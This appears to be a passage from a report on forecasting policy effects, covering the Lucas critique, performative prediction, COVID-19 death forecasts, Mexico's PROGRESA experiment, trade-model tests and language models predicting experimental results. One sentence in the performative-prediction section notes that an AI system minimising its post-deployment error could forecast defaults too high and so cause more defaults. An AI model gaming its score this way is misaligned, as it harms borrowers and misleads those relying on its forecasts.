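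Some responses are immediate, however. Lucas's example is an income tax surcharge that the government says is temporary. Households that expect it to end will largely maintain their spending, so the share of after-tax income they spend jumps at once. An analyst who claims that a relationship is stable should therefore check whether it held through earlier changes in the government's rules. If the data cover only one set of rules, the analyst can't check this, however steady the estimate looks.

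The unemployment benefit reform described at the start of this report would raise this problem if the ministry used it only in recessions. After a recession or two, employers might learn that the government tops up part-time workers' pay whenever business is bad, and cut hours sooner in the next one. Data from years in which the rule never changed would not show this.

### When people act on the published forecast

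In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because publishing a forecast can make it false. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani replied in 1954 that a forecast can allow for its own influence, and Herbert Simon made a similar argument about election polls in the same year. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, sets out their reasoning. If $P$ is the published forecast and $R(P)$ the outcome that follows, a correct public forecast is a number $P^*$ for which

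$$R(P^*) = P^*$$

Suppose the outcome is a percentage and a small change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. A forecast of 0 can't be too high, and a forecast of 100 can't be too low, so some forecast from 0 to 100 must be neither too high nor too low, which means it will come true.

To find such a number, the forecaster has to know $R$, including how many people will believe the forecast. However, *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) showed that in a model of a whole economy under uncertainty, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

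There can also be more than one correct forecast. Palacio-Vera distinguishes people who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, such as drivers avoiding a traffic jam, from people who do the same, such as depositors in a bank run. Forecasts tend to be self-defeating with the drivers and self-fulfilling with the depositors. Suppose that 5% of a bank's customers will withdraw their money if the finance ministry forecasts 5%, and 90% will if it forecasts 90%. Either forecast would be accurate, but the 90% forecast would destroy the bank.

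### Correcting a forecast that changes the outcome

A forecaster who doesn't know $R$ can publish a forecast, see what happens, and correct it. Machine-learning engineers do something similar when they retrain a model on recent data. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, worked out when this succeeds. They write $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the data that appear when a model with parameters $\theta$ is in use, and $\ell$ for the loss, a measure of the model's error. They then define two kinds of good model:

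- A model is **stable** if no other model would have a lower expected loss on the data that this model brings about, so retraining leaves it unchanged.
- A model is **optimal** if it has the lowest expected loss when each model is judged on the data that it would itself bring about:

$$\theta_{\text{optimal}} = \arg\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\, \ell(Z;\theta)$$

Suppose a health ministry publishes a yearly forecast of the shortage of nurses, in thousands. The shortage would be 10 if the ministry forecast none, and every thousand in the forecast attracts 500 extra recruits, so

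$$\text{outcome} = 10 - 0.5 \times \text{forecast}$$

If the ministry starts with a forecast of 0 and then always publishes the previous year's outcome as its forecast, the shortages are 10, 5, 7.5 and 6.25 in the first four years. They eventually settle at 6.67, where the forecast and the outcome agree.

If every thousand in the forecast instead attracts 1,500 recruits, the slope is −1.5. A forecast of 4 would still come true, but each correction makes the error one and a half times as large. A ministry that starts at 5 gets outcomes of 2.5, 6.25, 0.63 and 9.06, and then a surplus of nurses the following year.

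Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ measures how much the data change when the model changes, $\gamma$ how sharply the loss curves around its lowest point, and $\beta$ how abruptly the slope of the loss can change. For a single number and squared error, $\gamma/\beta$ is 1 and $\varepsilon$ is the size of the slope relating the outcome to the forecast, which is why −0.5 works and −1.5 doesn't. With a slope of −1.5, the ministry could still reach the right number by moving its forecast only halfway towards the latest outcome each year. Its forecasts would then go from 5 to 3.75, 4.06 and 3.98.

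Caution doesn't help if people's response changes abruptly at some forecast value. Suppose everyone avoids a clinic when the forecast chance of overcrowding is 50% or more, and everyone goes when it is lower. Then no single forecast can come true, and with retraining the forecast keeps alternating between 0% and 100%. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that forecasters can still efficiently find forecasts that are right on average if they may choose partly at random. But these forecasts may explain none of the variation in outcomes. Forecasts that switched at random between 49% and 51% would match the clinic's average rate of overcrowding but be far from the actual outcome every day.

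Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) point out in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that a stable forecast isn't always the most accurate one and can be far from optimal. In a version of the example in *Performative Prediction*, a bank charges risky borrowers more interest, so a borrower's chance of defaulting depends on the bank's forecast $f$ and equals $0.6 + 0.2f$. A forecast of 75% is stable because it produces a default rate of 75%. A forecast of 83% is too high, but its expected squared error is slightly lower, at 0.183 against 0.188. This is because it raises the default rate to 77%, and defaults are easier to predict when they are closer to certain. An AI system trained to minimise its error after deployment could therefore improve its score by forecasting too high and causing more defaults.

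Accuracy and good policy can also conflict in the nursing example with a slope of −0.5. The self-consistent forecast leaves the country 6,670 nurses short. Forecasting a shortage of 20,000 would attract enough recruits to end the shortage, so that forecast would be wrong by 20,000. The self-consistent forecast would therefore score higher on a test of accuracy alone, even though it leaves hospitals short of staff. The forecast of 20,000 would probably work only for a year or two, because potential recruits would stop believing the ministry.

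### Epidemic forecasts in 2020

Early forecasts of COVID-19 deaths may have been partly self-defeating. In March 2020 a team at Imperial College London predicted about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States "in an unmitigated epidemic". With mitigation, it predicted about 250,000 and 1.1 to 1.2 million, as *Should infectious disease modelling research be subject to ethics review?* recounts. A Swedish team predicted 96,000 deaths in Sweden by 1 July. According to *Predictions, Uncertainty, and Collective Epistemic Work*, Sweden had recorded 5,689 by the end of that week, about one-seventeenth of the forecast.

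People had changed their behaviour by then, often without a legal order. In *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion* (2020), Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson compared customer visits to similar US businesses across boundaries where only one side had a stay-at-home order. Total visits fell by 60 percentage points, and legal restrictions explained only 7 of those points. Visits began to fall before the orders and fell further in counties with more deaths. Customers also moved from busy shops to quieter ones. When states lifted their orders, the recovery was equally modest.

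An analyst who credited the orders with the whole fall would have overestimated their effect more than eightfold, because most of the fall came from caution that belonged in the baseline. The figure of 7 points may be somewhat too low, since an order on one side of a boundary could also have alarmed people on the other. The study is still strong evidence that people respond to an epidemic without being ordered to, but it doesn't show how much they responded to forecasts. News reports, local deaths and model results all reached them in the same few weeks, and many would have stayed at home even if nobody had published a forecast.

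This uncertainty has contributed to a dispute over how to score the forecasts. In a passage quoted in *The system-wide effects of dispatch, response and operational performance*, John Ioannidis and colleagues call the early efforts failures and blame poor data and wrong assumptions, among other things. *Mathematical Models for COVID-19 Pandemic* defends the modellers against a similar criticism. It argues that the highest death projections were worst cases that assumed no intervention, and that a dire forecast can change behaviour enough to reduce infections.

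The defence is right about the Imperial figure of 510,000. It was a conditional forecast whose condition never held, so the actual number of deaths can't refute it. But a low death toll can't show that the forecast was right or that it saved lives either. The Swedish figure is harder to defend. Voluntary caution probably explains some of the gap between forecast and actual deaths, but the model may also have overestimated how deadly or contagious the virus was, and we can't tell from the death count how much each contributed. If forecasters may attribute any shortfall to their own influence, a death toll below the forecast can never count as evidence against it.

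A fairer test would rerun the model with the actual fall in contacts and compare the result with recorded deaths. Kehoe, Polo and Sancho did something similar when they added the drought and the oil price to their model of Spain. The rerun would test the part of the model that describes the disease. To test the forecast of behaviour separately, the modellers would have to state in advance how they expect people to react.

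Other teams published forecasts of what would actually happen and updated them regularly. *Predictive performance of international COVID-19 mortality forecasting models* (Friedman, Liu and colleagues, 2021) scored seven models that covered many countries. For forecasts made in October 2020, the median error in total deaths was 1.0% after one week and 26.9% after twelve. Forecasts of when daily deaths would peak were off by a median of 8 days when made one week ahead and 29 days when made eight weeks ahead. The scores for total deaths make the models look more accurate than they were, because the totals include everyone who had died before the forecast. The researchers belonged to the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), whose own model was one of the seven.

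In an earlier version of the same study, the twelve-week error for forecasts made in July was 23.7% for IHME's model and 98.8% for Imperial's. According to the published version, the baseline of Imperial's model assumed that current mobility and restrictions would persist. That assumption makes forecasts too high if people become more careful as deaths rise. So part of Imperial's poor score may come from treating a conditional forecast as a prediction of what people would do.

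Modelling people's reactions seems to improve long-term forecasts. Rahmandad, Xu and Ghaffarzadegan (2022), in *Enhancing long-term forecasting*, examined the US death projections that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had collected. The better long-term projections tended to come from models that included behavioural reactions and the mechanism of transmission. This is only a correlation, and teams that modelled behaviour may also have been more careful in other ways. According to *Implicit feedback policies for COVID-19*, only one of the models used to forecast deaths explicitly assumed that the government would change its policy as the epidemic got worse.

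An accurate forecast can still be based on a wrong account of behaviour. In *Epidemic Forecasting and Behavioral Response Estimation with a Behavior-Coupled SEIR Model*, Hong, Das and colleagues (2026) multiply the usual infection rate by $1 - x$, where $x$ is the share of people who keep their distance from others. This share rises or falls according to four numbers describing people's incentives, which they estimate from the course of the epidemic. On hospital data from four US states, the model's short- and medium-term forecasts were more accurate than those of a standard model without behaviour.

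The researchers also tested the method on simulated epidemics, for which they knew the true incentives. In two of the six scenarios, infections peaked once and then died away. The forecasts followed the infections closely, but the estimated incentives were badly wrong. The errors in the four numbers describing the incentives typically added up to 3.0 in one scenario and 3.6 in the other, while the true values (ignoring signs) added up to 4.55 and 4.15. A government could have used these forecasts to decide how many hospital beds to prepare, but it would have needed accurate incentives to predict the effect of paying people to stay at home.

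Few researchers test their forecasts against data. Hong and colleagues cite a 2024 review of COVID-19 models in which people's behaviour responds to the epidemic. Researchers had fitted their models to data in 68% of the studies reviewed, but had compared forecasts with data in only 25%.

### AI forecasters and AI advisers

Lucas's argument also applies to machine-learning models, because they learn from behaviour under past rules. *SL-BiLEM* (2026), a paper on epidemic modelling, notes that pattern-matching forecasters do well on conditions like those in their training data but can't be used to examine alternative policies. Adding the policy as an input only partly solves this. If every investment credit in the training data was permanent, it has no examples of firms hurrying to use one before it expires, so even an excellent backtest on that data would be no evidence that the model can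 forecast the effects of a temporary credit.

A large language model might do better, because its training text describes many countries and periods and includes economists' explanations of why people reacted as they did. It may well predict that firms will rush to use an expiring credit. But recognising the direction of a response is much easier than estimating its size, and the issue in Lucas's example was whether the effect was 1 or 4.5 times as large. To test whether a language model does better, researchers would need cases in which the rules changed after its training cutoff, and would have to score the forecasts for the period after the change separately.

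Widespread AI advice could also change the behaviour that the models predict. Cheap tax advice might let ordinary taxpayers find savings that only the rich used to pay for, making the tax base more elastic than older research estimated. Firms whose AI systems read every bill and budget speech might work out the government's policy rule within weeks, which would weaken the argument, made in reply to Lucas, that people adapt slowly. Both effects are plausible but have not been measured.

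A further risk is that many people will consult the same model, or similar ones, and respond together. In the nursing example, suppose that a forecast shortage of a thousand would attract 1,500 recruits if every potential recruit saw it. If a share $m$ of them consult the model, then

$$\text{outcome} = 10 - 1.5m \times \text{forecast}$$

When a third of them use it, the slope is −0.5, and yearly correction brings the forecast to 6.67, as before. When more than two-thirds use it, yearly correction produces growing swings between shortage and surplus. The model would have a good record from its early years, then become unreliable because so many people used it. If people instead consulted different models with unrelated errors, some would overestimate the shortage and others would underestimate it, so their mistakes would partly cancel out.

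This calculation uses an invented case, and the theorems in *Performative Prediction* cover one model at a time. They can't be used to work out how large the slope is for a real policy forecast. A government could measure it for forecasts about local conditions. For example, the health ministry could publish its regional forecasts in a randomly chosen half of the regions, keep them private in the rest, and compare recruitment between the two groups.

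## Testing models against experiments they were not fitted to

A randomised experiment, such as the health ministry's trial of published forecasts, comes closer than any other method to revealing the counterfactual. If the ministry chooses at random which regions see the forecast, and there are enough regions, the two groups will be alike on average in everything else. The regions that don't see the forecast (the control group) then show roughly what would have happened without it in the regions that do (the treatment group). The difference between the groups' average outcomes is the treatment effect. A recession affects both groups, so an error in the baseline doesn't distort the result.

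Random assignment is important because the people who join a programme usually differ from those who don't. *The Best of Both Worlds* (Todd and Wolpin, 2023) describes a well-known 1986 test by Robert LaLonde. He replaced the control group in a randomised trial of job training with people from national surveys, then applied the standard statistical corrections. The estimates varied widely and were often far from the trial's result. Later methods have done better when the comparison group came from the same local labour markets and answered the same surveys, but economists still disagree about how much to trust them.

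An experiment can also test a forecasting model. The modeller fits the model without data on people subject to the policy, forecasts what the treatment group will do, and compares the forecast with what the group did. David Wise did this in 1985 with a trial of rent subsidies, fitting a model of housing demand to the control group alone. A good forecast for a group left out of the fitting is much stronger evidence for the model than a good fit to the data used to build it. Because the treatment and control groups contain the same mix of people, differences in who is in each group can't explain a bad forecast.

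### Mexico's school subsidies

In 1997 Mexico began PROGRESA, a programme that pays poor rural families whose children attend at least 85% of school days. In 1998 the monthly payment ranged from 70 pesos for a child in the third grade to 225 for a boy and 255 for a girl in the ninth. Together with some smaller grants, these payments raised the average family's income by about a quarter. The government randomly assigned 320 villages to receive the payments from late 1998 and 186 to serve as controls.

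In *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model*, Todd and Wolpin (2003) modelled how a couple decides each year whether to have another child, and whether each child aged 6 to 15 will go to school, stay at home or (from the age of 12) work for pay. The couple considers the effects on later years as well as the current one. Todd and Wolpin fitted the model to landless families in the control villages in 1997 and 1998, and in the treatment villages in 1997. None of these families had received a subsidy.

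It may seem impossible to learn the effect of a subsidy from families who never had one, especially since school was free and there were no differences in fees to study. Todd and Wolpin used children's wages instead. In a simplified version of their model, a family with one child chooses between school and work, and the probability that the child goes to school is

$$1 - \Phi\left(\frac{w - \alpha}{\sigma}\right)$$

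where $w$ is what the child could earn, $\alpha$ is the average value in pesos that parents place on schooling, and $\sigma$ measures how much this value varies between families. $\Phi$ gives the share of a normal distribution below a given point. A subsidy of $b$ replaces $w$ with $w - b$. A family whose child could earn 500 pesos, and who would receive 200 for sending the child to school, gives up 300 by doing so. The model therefore treats it like an unsubsidised family whose child could earn only 300. Wages were higher in villages closer to a city, which supplied some of the variation that the method needs.

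The table compares the full model's forecasts with the results for children aged 12 to 15, when many drop out. The ranges for the measured effect come from three ways of calculating it: comparing the two groups of villages, comparing the treatment villages before and after the payments began, and combining both comparisons.

| | Girls | Boys |
|---|---|---|
| Attendance with the subsidy, forecast | 74.9% | 77.1% |
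| Attendance with the subsidy, actual | 74.4% | 76.3% |
| Measured effect of the subsidy | 7.9 to 11.5 points | 3.1 to 6.8 points |
| Forecast effect, using actual attendance as the baseline | 6.4 to 10.1 points | 7.7 to 10.8 points |
| Forecast effect, using the model's own baseline | 10.9 to 11.7 points | 10.7 to 12.1 points |

Todd and Wolpin conclude that the model forecast the effect accurately, though better for girls than for boys. The first two rows match closely for both, but they compare attendance levels, not the subsidy's effect. In the control villages in 1998, 72.5% of boys attended school, while the model's figure was 68.8%. The model started too low for boys and then added too large an effect, and a test that checked only attendance under the subsidy would have missed both errors because they nearly cancelled out. For girls, the forecast effect is inside or near the measured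 range with either baseline.

However, the measured effects are imprecise. The comparison between villages in 1998 covers only 262 subsidised boys and 182 others. The estimated effect for boys is 3.8 points, with a rough 95% range of about −4 to 12. For girls the range is about −1 to 17. The experiment therefore can't show that the forecast for boys was wrong, and it could easily have missed a fairly bad forecast for girls. When researchers included families who owned land, the measured effect for boys was about as large as for girls. Landless boys may respond less than other boys, or the small sample may have understated their response.

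The forecasts were worst for children aged 13 to 15 who had finished primary school but were behind for their age. The model predicted that 58.7% of these girls and 66.7% of these boys would attend school with the subsidy, but only 51.5% and 58.3% did. These samples were smaller still, at 66 girls and 96 boys. But a government would particularly want accurate forecasts for this group, because so many of them leave school.

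Todd and Wolpin also knew the experiment's results, although they did not use them to fit the model. Todd had already co-written a study of PROGRESA's effect on enrolment in 2000. There is no sign that they adjusted the model to match, but a researcher who knows the answer can stop revising when the forecast looks right. The problem is worse with a language model, because the results may also have leaked into its training data.

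### Forecasting subsidies that nobody has tried

The experiment measured the effect of one set of payments. A model that forecasts this effect well can also simulate others, which is the main reason for building one. Todd and Wolpin simulated families from marriage onwards under several alternatives:

| Policy | Years of schooling, girls | Years of schooling, boys | Cost per family, pesos |
|---|---|---|---|
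| No subsidy | 6.29 | 6.42 | 0 |
| Actual subsidy | 6.83 | 6.96 | 26,096 |
| Half the subsidy | 6.56 | 6.68 | 12,318 |
| Double the subsidy | 7.30 | 7.44 | 59,956 |
| Payments from grade 6 only | 6.67 | 6.79 | 15,691 |
| Payments from grade 6 only, 43% higher | 6.97 | 7.07 | 25,193 |
| 30,000 pesos for finishing grade 9 | 6.50 | 6.58 | 36,996 |
| 5,000 pesos a year with no conditions | 6.41 | 6.53 | 237,000 |

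Some of these results would be hard to guess. In the model, ending the payments for younger children, nearly all of whom attend school anyway, loses about 30% of the gain in schooling. This is because money for a younger child makes it easier for the family to keep an older one in school. If the government spent the savings on higher payments for older children, the gain would be a fifth to a quarter larger than under the actual subsidy, at slightly lower cost.

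The experiment supports some of these forecasts much more than others. Halving the subsidy is a modest change to something the government tried. The bonus for finishing grade 9 is much less like what it tried, and the model's baseline for that grade is poor. The model predicts that 20% of girls and 23% of boys would finish grade 9 without a subsidy, but about 31% of 16- to 20-year-olds from eligible families had finished it. The experiment also tested forecasts one year ahead, whereas the forecasts in the table must cover a whole childhood. When Todd and Wolpin simulated families from marriage without a subsidy, predicted attendance at ages 12 to 15 was 6 to 10 points too low.

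All the forecasts also depend on the assumption that a peso of subsidy affects parents in the same way as a peso of lost wages. Todd and Wolpin could not relax this assumption, because they fitted their model without the data on subsidised families. In *Education Choices in Mexico*, Attanasio, Meghir and Santiago (2009) used the experimental data to fit their model, so they could estimate the two effects separately. A later version of their study found that the grant raised enrolment much more than an equal cut in children's wages would. If that is right, a model based on wages should forecast too small an effect. Todd and Wolpin's forecast for boys was apparently too large, so their model may contain another error in the opposite direction. One successful forecast can't rule out such a pair of errors, and they might not offset each other under a different subsidy.

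A model of how people make decisions is a better basis for forecasting a new policy than extending a past trend. Todd and Wolpin cite a 1992 study of a bonus that one firm offered to workers who retired early. In that study, a model of how workers weigh their future income forecast the departures better than a purely statistical model did.

### When the whole economy gets the policy

Governments can't randomly assign national economies to a trade war, so the comparisons described earlier between trade forecasts and later outcomes mixed the effects of tariffs with the effects of everything else that happened. *Putting Quantitative Models to the Test* (Adão, Costinot and Donaldson, 2024) presents a test that tries to separate the two by using differences between products.

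A trade war raises tariffs on some products more than on others. Suppose that the other events of the period, such as a drought or a change in fashion, have nothing to do with which products face the higher tariffs. If the model has the effects of the tariffs right, the gap between the observed and forecast change for each product reflects only those other events. The gaps should then be unrelated to the tariffs. The test measures this with

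$$\hat{\beta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} z_n\,(\text{observed}_n - \text{forecast}_n)$$

where $N$ is the number of outcomes and $z_n$ measures how exposed outcome $n$ is to the tariff changes, compared with the average. Economists call $z$ an instrumental variable, meaning that it is related to the policy but unrelated to the other causes of the outcome. If the model is right, $\hat{\beta}$ should be close to zero.

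In an invented example with four products, a new tariff applies to the first two, and the model forecasts that it will raise their prices by 8%.

| Product | $z$ | Forecast price change | Observed price change | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel (tariff) | +1 | 8% | 13% | +5 |
| Toys (tariff) | +1 | 8% | 3% | −5 |
| Coffee (no tariff) | −1 | 0% | 5% | +5 |
| Paper (no tariff) | −1 | 0% | −5% | −5 |

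Here $\hat{\beta}$ is $(5 - 5 - 5 + 5)/4 = 0$, so the model passes. The correlation between the forecast and observed changes is only 0.62, and if the other events were ten times as large, it would fall to 0.08 while $\hat{\beta}$ stayed at zero. If the model had instead forecast a 2% rise for both steel and toys, the correlation would still be 0.62, because correlation ignores the scale of the forecasts, but $\hat{\beta}$ would rise to 3 and the model would fail. In real data the other events never cancel exactly, so the test needs thousands of products and a standard error, which shows how far chance could move the result.

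Adão and colleagues applied the test to Pablo Fajgelbaum and three co-authors' model of the US–China trade war that began in 2018. The model had estimated that the trade war cost the United States $7.2 billion, or 0.04% of GDP. A tariff on one product can affect the prices of many others, so Adão and colleagues calculated each $z_n$ from all the tariff changes, using the model's estimates of these effects. They also weighted the outcomes so that, if the model's errors take a fairly simple form, $\hat{\beta}$ estimates the average error in its forecast of national welfare as a percentage of GDP.

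| Outcomes tested | Observed response | Forecast response | Difference ($\hat{\beta}$) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 24,193 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Export prices | 1.14 | 1.21 | −0.07 | 0.84 |
| Import prices | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| Tariff revenue | 1.14 | 0.37 | 0.77 | 0.21 |

The correlation between forecast and observed changes was 0.04, which would look like a complete failure by the standard of the earlier comparisons. But the difference between the two for all outcomes together was well within two standard errors of zero, so the test didn't reject the model's forecast of welfare. Adão and colleagues regard the estimated error as small and conclude that the model is useful for this question.

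That conclusion seems too generous. An error of 0.15% of GDP is small for the US economy but nearly four times the forecast loss. Two standard errors on either side gives a range of roughly −0.3% to 0.6%, so the data are compatible with a loss several times larger than the forecast or with a substantial gain. The test does have some power, because it rejected some of the alternative values the researchers tried for two of the model's three elasticities. Passing it is evidence against a large error in the welfare forecast, but doesn't confirm the figure of 0.04%.

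When the researchers tested the outcomes separately, the model failed on import prices and tariff revenue. On the test's scale, both responded to the tariffs two and a half to just over three times as strongly as the model forecast. The combined test probably missed this because the estimate for export prices is so noisy. A finance ministry should therefore not rely on this model to forecast tariff revenue, even though it passed the test on welfare.

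The test also depends on the tariffs being unrelated to other events. If a government protects industries that are already in decline, the gaps will be related to the tariffs even if the model is perfect, and the test will wrongly indicate that the model is at fault. Because the test compares products with each other, it also can't detect an error that is the same for all of them. Suppose the tariffs in the example also weakened the currency, raising all four prices by another 3%, and the model missed this. Every gap would grow by 3, but the increases would cancel out in the formula, and $\hat{\beta}$ would still be zero.

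### From a trial to a national policy

PROGRESA's experiment avoids these problems, but its results may not hold when a programme grows. When more children go to school, employers have fewer children to hire and may offer higher wages, which draws some children back to work. By the time of the 2003 study the programme covered about 40% of Mexico's rural households, enough to make this plausible. Todd and Wolpin simulated the subsidy together with a 25% rise in children's wages. The gain in schooling shrank by 15% for girls and 31% for boys. They chose 25% for illustration because they didn't know how strongly employers would respond.

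The experiment would have captured some of this effect, because the government assigned the subsidy to whole villages and wages could adjust within each one. But Todd and Wolpin tested the model on the first school year of payments, and wages may take longer to change. A trial that assigned the subsidy to individual families would miss even the local effect, since subsidised and unsubsidised children in the same village would face the same wages.

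The ministry that wants to let people keep more of their unemployment benefit has a worse version of this problem. Suppose it tries the rule on 1,000 randomly chosen claimants in a large city, and 50 more of them find part-time work than in an equally large control group. If employers created those jobs because applicants were easier to find, a national policy would reduce unemployment. But if the number of jobs is fixed, the 50 took jobs that other people would have had, and a national policy would not reduce unemployment. The trial gives the same result in both cases. To tell them apart, the ministry could assign whole cities to the new rule and compare total employment, although it would have far fewer units to compare.

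Results may also fail to transfer to other places. The families Todd and Wolpin studied lived in villages an average of 136 kilometres from a city, and only about a quarter of the families had a secondary school in their village. Mexico was already extending PROGRESA to towns, where schools are closer and children have different jobs available. A model can adjust for such differences if it includes them, as Todd and Wolpin's does for distance to school, but the village experiment doesn't test whether the adjustment is right. The difference in results between landless boys and all boys suggests an effect can vary a good deal even within the same villages.

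Most policies are never tested in an experiment. A central bank, for example, can't set different interest rates for randomly chosen households. Trials are also expensive, and governments find it hard to deny a benefit to a control group for long, so a typical trial tests one version of a policy for a few years. Governments that do run trials often record too little to test a model. Todd and Wolpin could make their forecast only because Mexico's surveys had covered children's wages, parents' income and the schooling of every child in the family. A government can add such questions cheaply when it plans a trial, but it can't collect answers from before the policy once the policy has begun.

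## Language models that predict the results of experiments

If a language model could predict the results of a trial, a ministry could estimate a policy's effects in an afternoon, even if the policy will never get a trial. Researchers have tested language models on hundreds of finished experiments. The models are often good at predicting which treatment will work best, but they are less reliable about the size of the effect, which a ministry needs to know to set a budget.

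### Turning simulated answers into an effect

The best-known test is a 2026 *Nature* study by Ashwini Ashokkumar, Luke Hewitt and colleagues. They collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 119,330 participants and 469 treatment effects. In a typical survey experiment, some participants read a message, others read a different text or none, and everyone answers the same questions.

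The researchers used GPT-4, an OpenAI model that is now several generations old. They described an imaginary American to the model, showed it the text that one group of participants had read, and asked how this person would answer the survey question. They repeated this for many imaginary people and for each version of the text. They then calculated the predicted treatment effect as the average simulated answer with the message minus the average without it, rather than asking the model for the effect directly. If simulated support for a tax averages 4.5 on a seven-point scale with the message and 4.1 without it, the predicted effect is 0.4.

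As in a microsimulation, an error cancels out only if it is the same with and without the message. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith 2026), a test for the Pew Research Center, found that simulated respondents tend to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and make some opinions look almost universal. If 98% of the simulated people already support a measure, no message can raise simulated support by more than two points, whatever its effect on real people.

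GPT-4's predictions closely matched the pattern of real effects, with a correlation of 0.85 in an earlier version of the study, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues. The correlation was 0.90 for unpublished studies, which could not have been in the training data, so leakage probably doesn't explain the result. In the published version, the predictions were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts, a fairly demanding comparison because averaging many people's guesses cancels out some of their individual mistakes. Combining GPT-4's predictions with the human ones gave better forecasts than either alone, according to a commentary by the economist Steve Bickley.

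Bickley also reports that GPT-4's main weakness was systematically predicting effects about twice as large as the real ones. The model was somewhat more accurate for white and Republican participants than for others.

The study also included 15 megastudies, which are large experiments that compare many treatments on the same outcome. Across their 606 effects, the correlations were lower, though still similar to those of pooled expert forecasts. Part of the drop may be because a high correlation across many experiments can come from predicting which topics people are easily persuaded about, even if the model can't predict which message on a topic works best. Suppose two messages in one experiment have true effects of 1 and 2, and two messages in another have true effects of 9 and 10. A model that predicts 2, 1, 10 and 9 has a correlation of 0.97 with the truth, but it picks the wrong message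 in both experiments. A ministry choosing between versions of one letter has a problem more like a megastudy, because it needs to compare treatments on the same outcome.

### Why a perfect correlation can give a wrong budget

Suppose the ministry wants more people to claim a benefit they are entitled to, and has drafted three letters to send to a million of them. Each extra claimant will receive €1,000 a year. A language model predicts the effect of each letter on the share of people who claim:

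| Letter | True effect | Predicted effect | Actual extra spending | Predicted extra spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 point | 2 points | €10 million | €20 million |
| B | 2 points | 4 points | €20 million | €40 million |
| C | 3 points | 6 points | €30 million | €60 million |

The correlation between true and predicted effects is exactly 1, and the ministry would correctly choose letter C. But it would spend only half of any budget based on the predictions. It could also send a letter that isn't worth the postage. If a letter must raise claims by at least 1.5 points to be worth sending, letter A's predicted effect meets that threshold but its true effect does not.

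A different error can even lead the ministry to choose the wrong letter. Predictions of 11, 12 and 13 points would also correlate perfectly with the true effects. If letter C costs twice as much to send as letter A, it is still the better buy, because it has three times the effect. But in these predictions C has barely more effect than A, so the ministry would choose A.

The right correction for a model's predictions seems to vary from one kind of experiment to another. The survey experiments would suggest dividing GPT-4's predicted effects by two, because they were too large. Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* describes a test in which the predicted effects were too small. The news site Upworthy had shown readers different headlines for the same story and recorded how many people clicked on each. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, predicted the share of readers who would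 click. Its predictions implied only 39% of the true effect, and halving them would have left about a fifth.

### Predicting the direction of field experiments

Field experiments are closer to policy than survey experiments, because they change something in people's lives and record what those people then do. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) uses 276 field experiments from leading economics journals, on subjects such as job discrimination, school incentives and health insurance. Claude 3 Opus extracted 1,261 conclusions from the papers and wrote two false versions of each. A GPT model then read a description of the experiment and had to pick the true conclusion from the three.

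For example, one true conclusion was that housing vouchers reduce employment. The alternatives were that vouchers increase employment and that there is no relationship. The model picked correctly 78% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guessing. However, it only had to get the direction right, because any numbers were removed from the conclusions ("increases income by 30%" became "increases income").

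When the researchers repeated each question, the model was right almost every time on 71% of the conclusions and wrong almost every time on 18%. Asking again or taking a majority vote would therefore not catch most of the errors. The model did worst on experiments about ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas, subjects that come up often in social policy.

Tests built from published experiments also contain few null results, because journals prefer to publish treatments that had an effect. A model that never chooses "no relationship" would lose few marks on such a test, and would have only two options left to guess between. But a ministry often needs to know whether a measure will have any effect at all. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) cites a replication of 156 psychology and management experiments in which simulated participants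 reproduced up to 81% of the main effects. They also produced statistically significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where real participants had shown none. One reason may be that simulated participants are cheap, and with enough of them even a tiny difference between two averages becomes statistically significant.

### Predicting sizes with current models

The most encouraging evidence on predicting the size of effects comes from newer models. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) tests whether models can forecast effects from the plans that economists file publicly before they run a study. The models had no web access and forecast each effect directly instead of simulating participants. They also gave a range that should contain the result 80% of the time. Vivalt used only studies whose results became public after a model's training cutoff,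 which left 1,459 questions from 36 papers.

The questions cover very different outcomes, so Vivalt expressed the effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much an outcome varies between people. Half of the forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were within 0.053 SD of the reported effect. Suppose that 20% of people on unemployment benefit work part-time. The standard deviation of a yes-or-no outcome with that average is $\sqrt{0.2 \times 0.8} = 0.4$, or 40 percentage points, so an error of 0.053 SD is about 2 percentage points. If the ministry's new rule would actually lead 5% of claimants to take a part-time job, a typical error would be to forecast 3% or 7%. That would be much better than what the ministry had before, which was two assumptions, nobody and one in twenty, and no evidence to choose between them.

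Effects in economics are usually small, so a forecast of no effect also has small errors. Vivalt therefore compared the models with simple alternatives on the 21 most recent papers. The table shows root-mean-square errors calculated from Vivalt's results. This measure gives more weight to large errors.

| Forecast | Typical error (SD) |
|---|---|
| No effect | 0.20 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.19 |
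| GPT-5.1 | 0.17 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.15 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.15 |

A forecast of no effect is wrong by the size of the effect, so 0.20 is also the typical effect size. Some of the models' error comes from sampling noise in the studies. Where Vivalt could subtract that noise, Astra's typical error fell to 0.12, about 60% of the typical effect. The forecasts contain information about effect size, but many are still too inaccurate for costing a policy.

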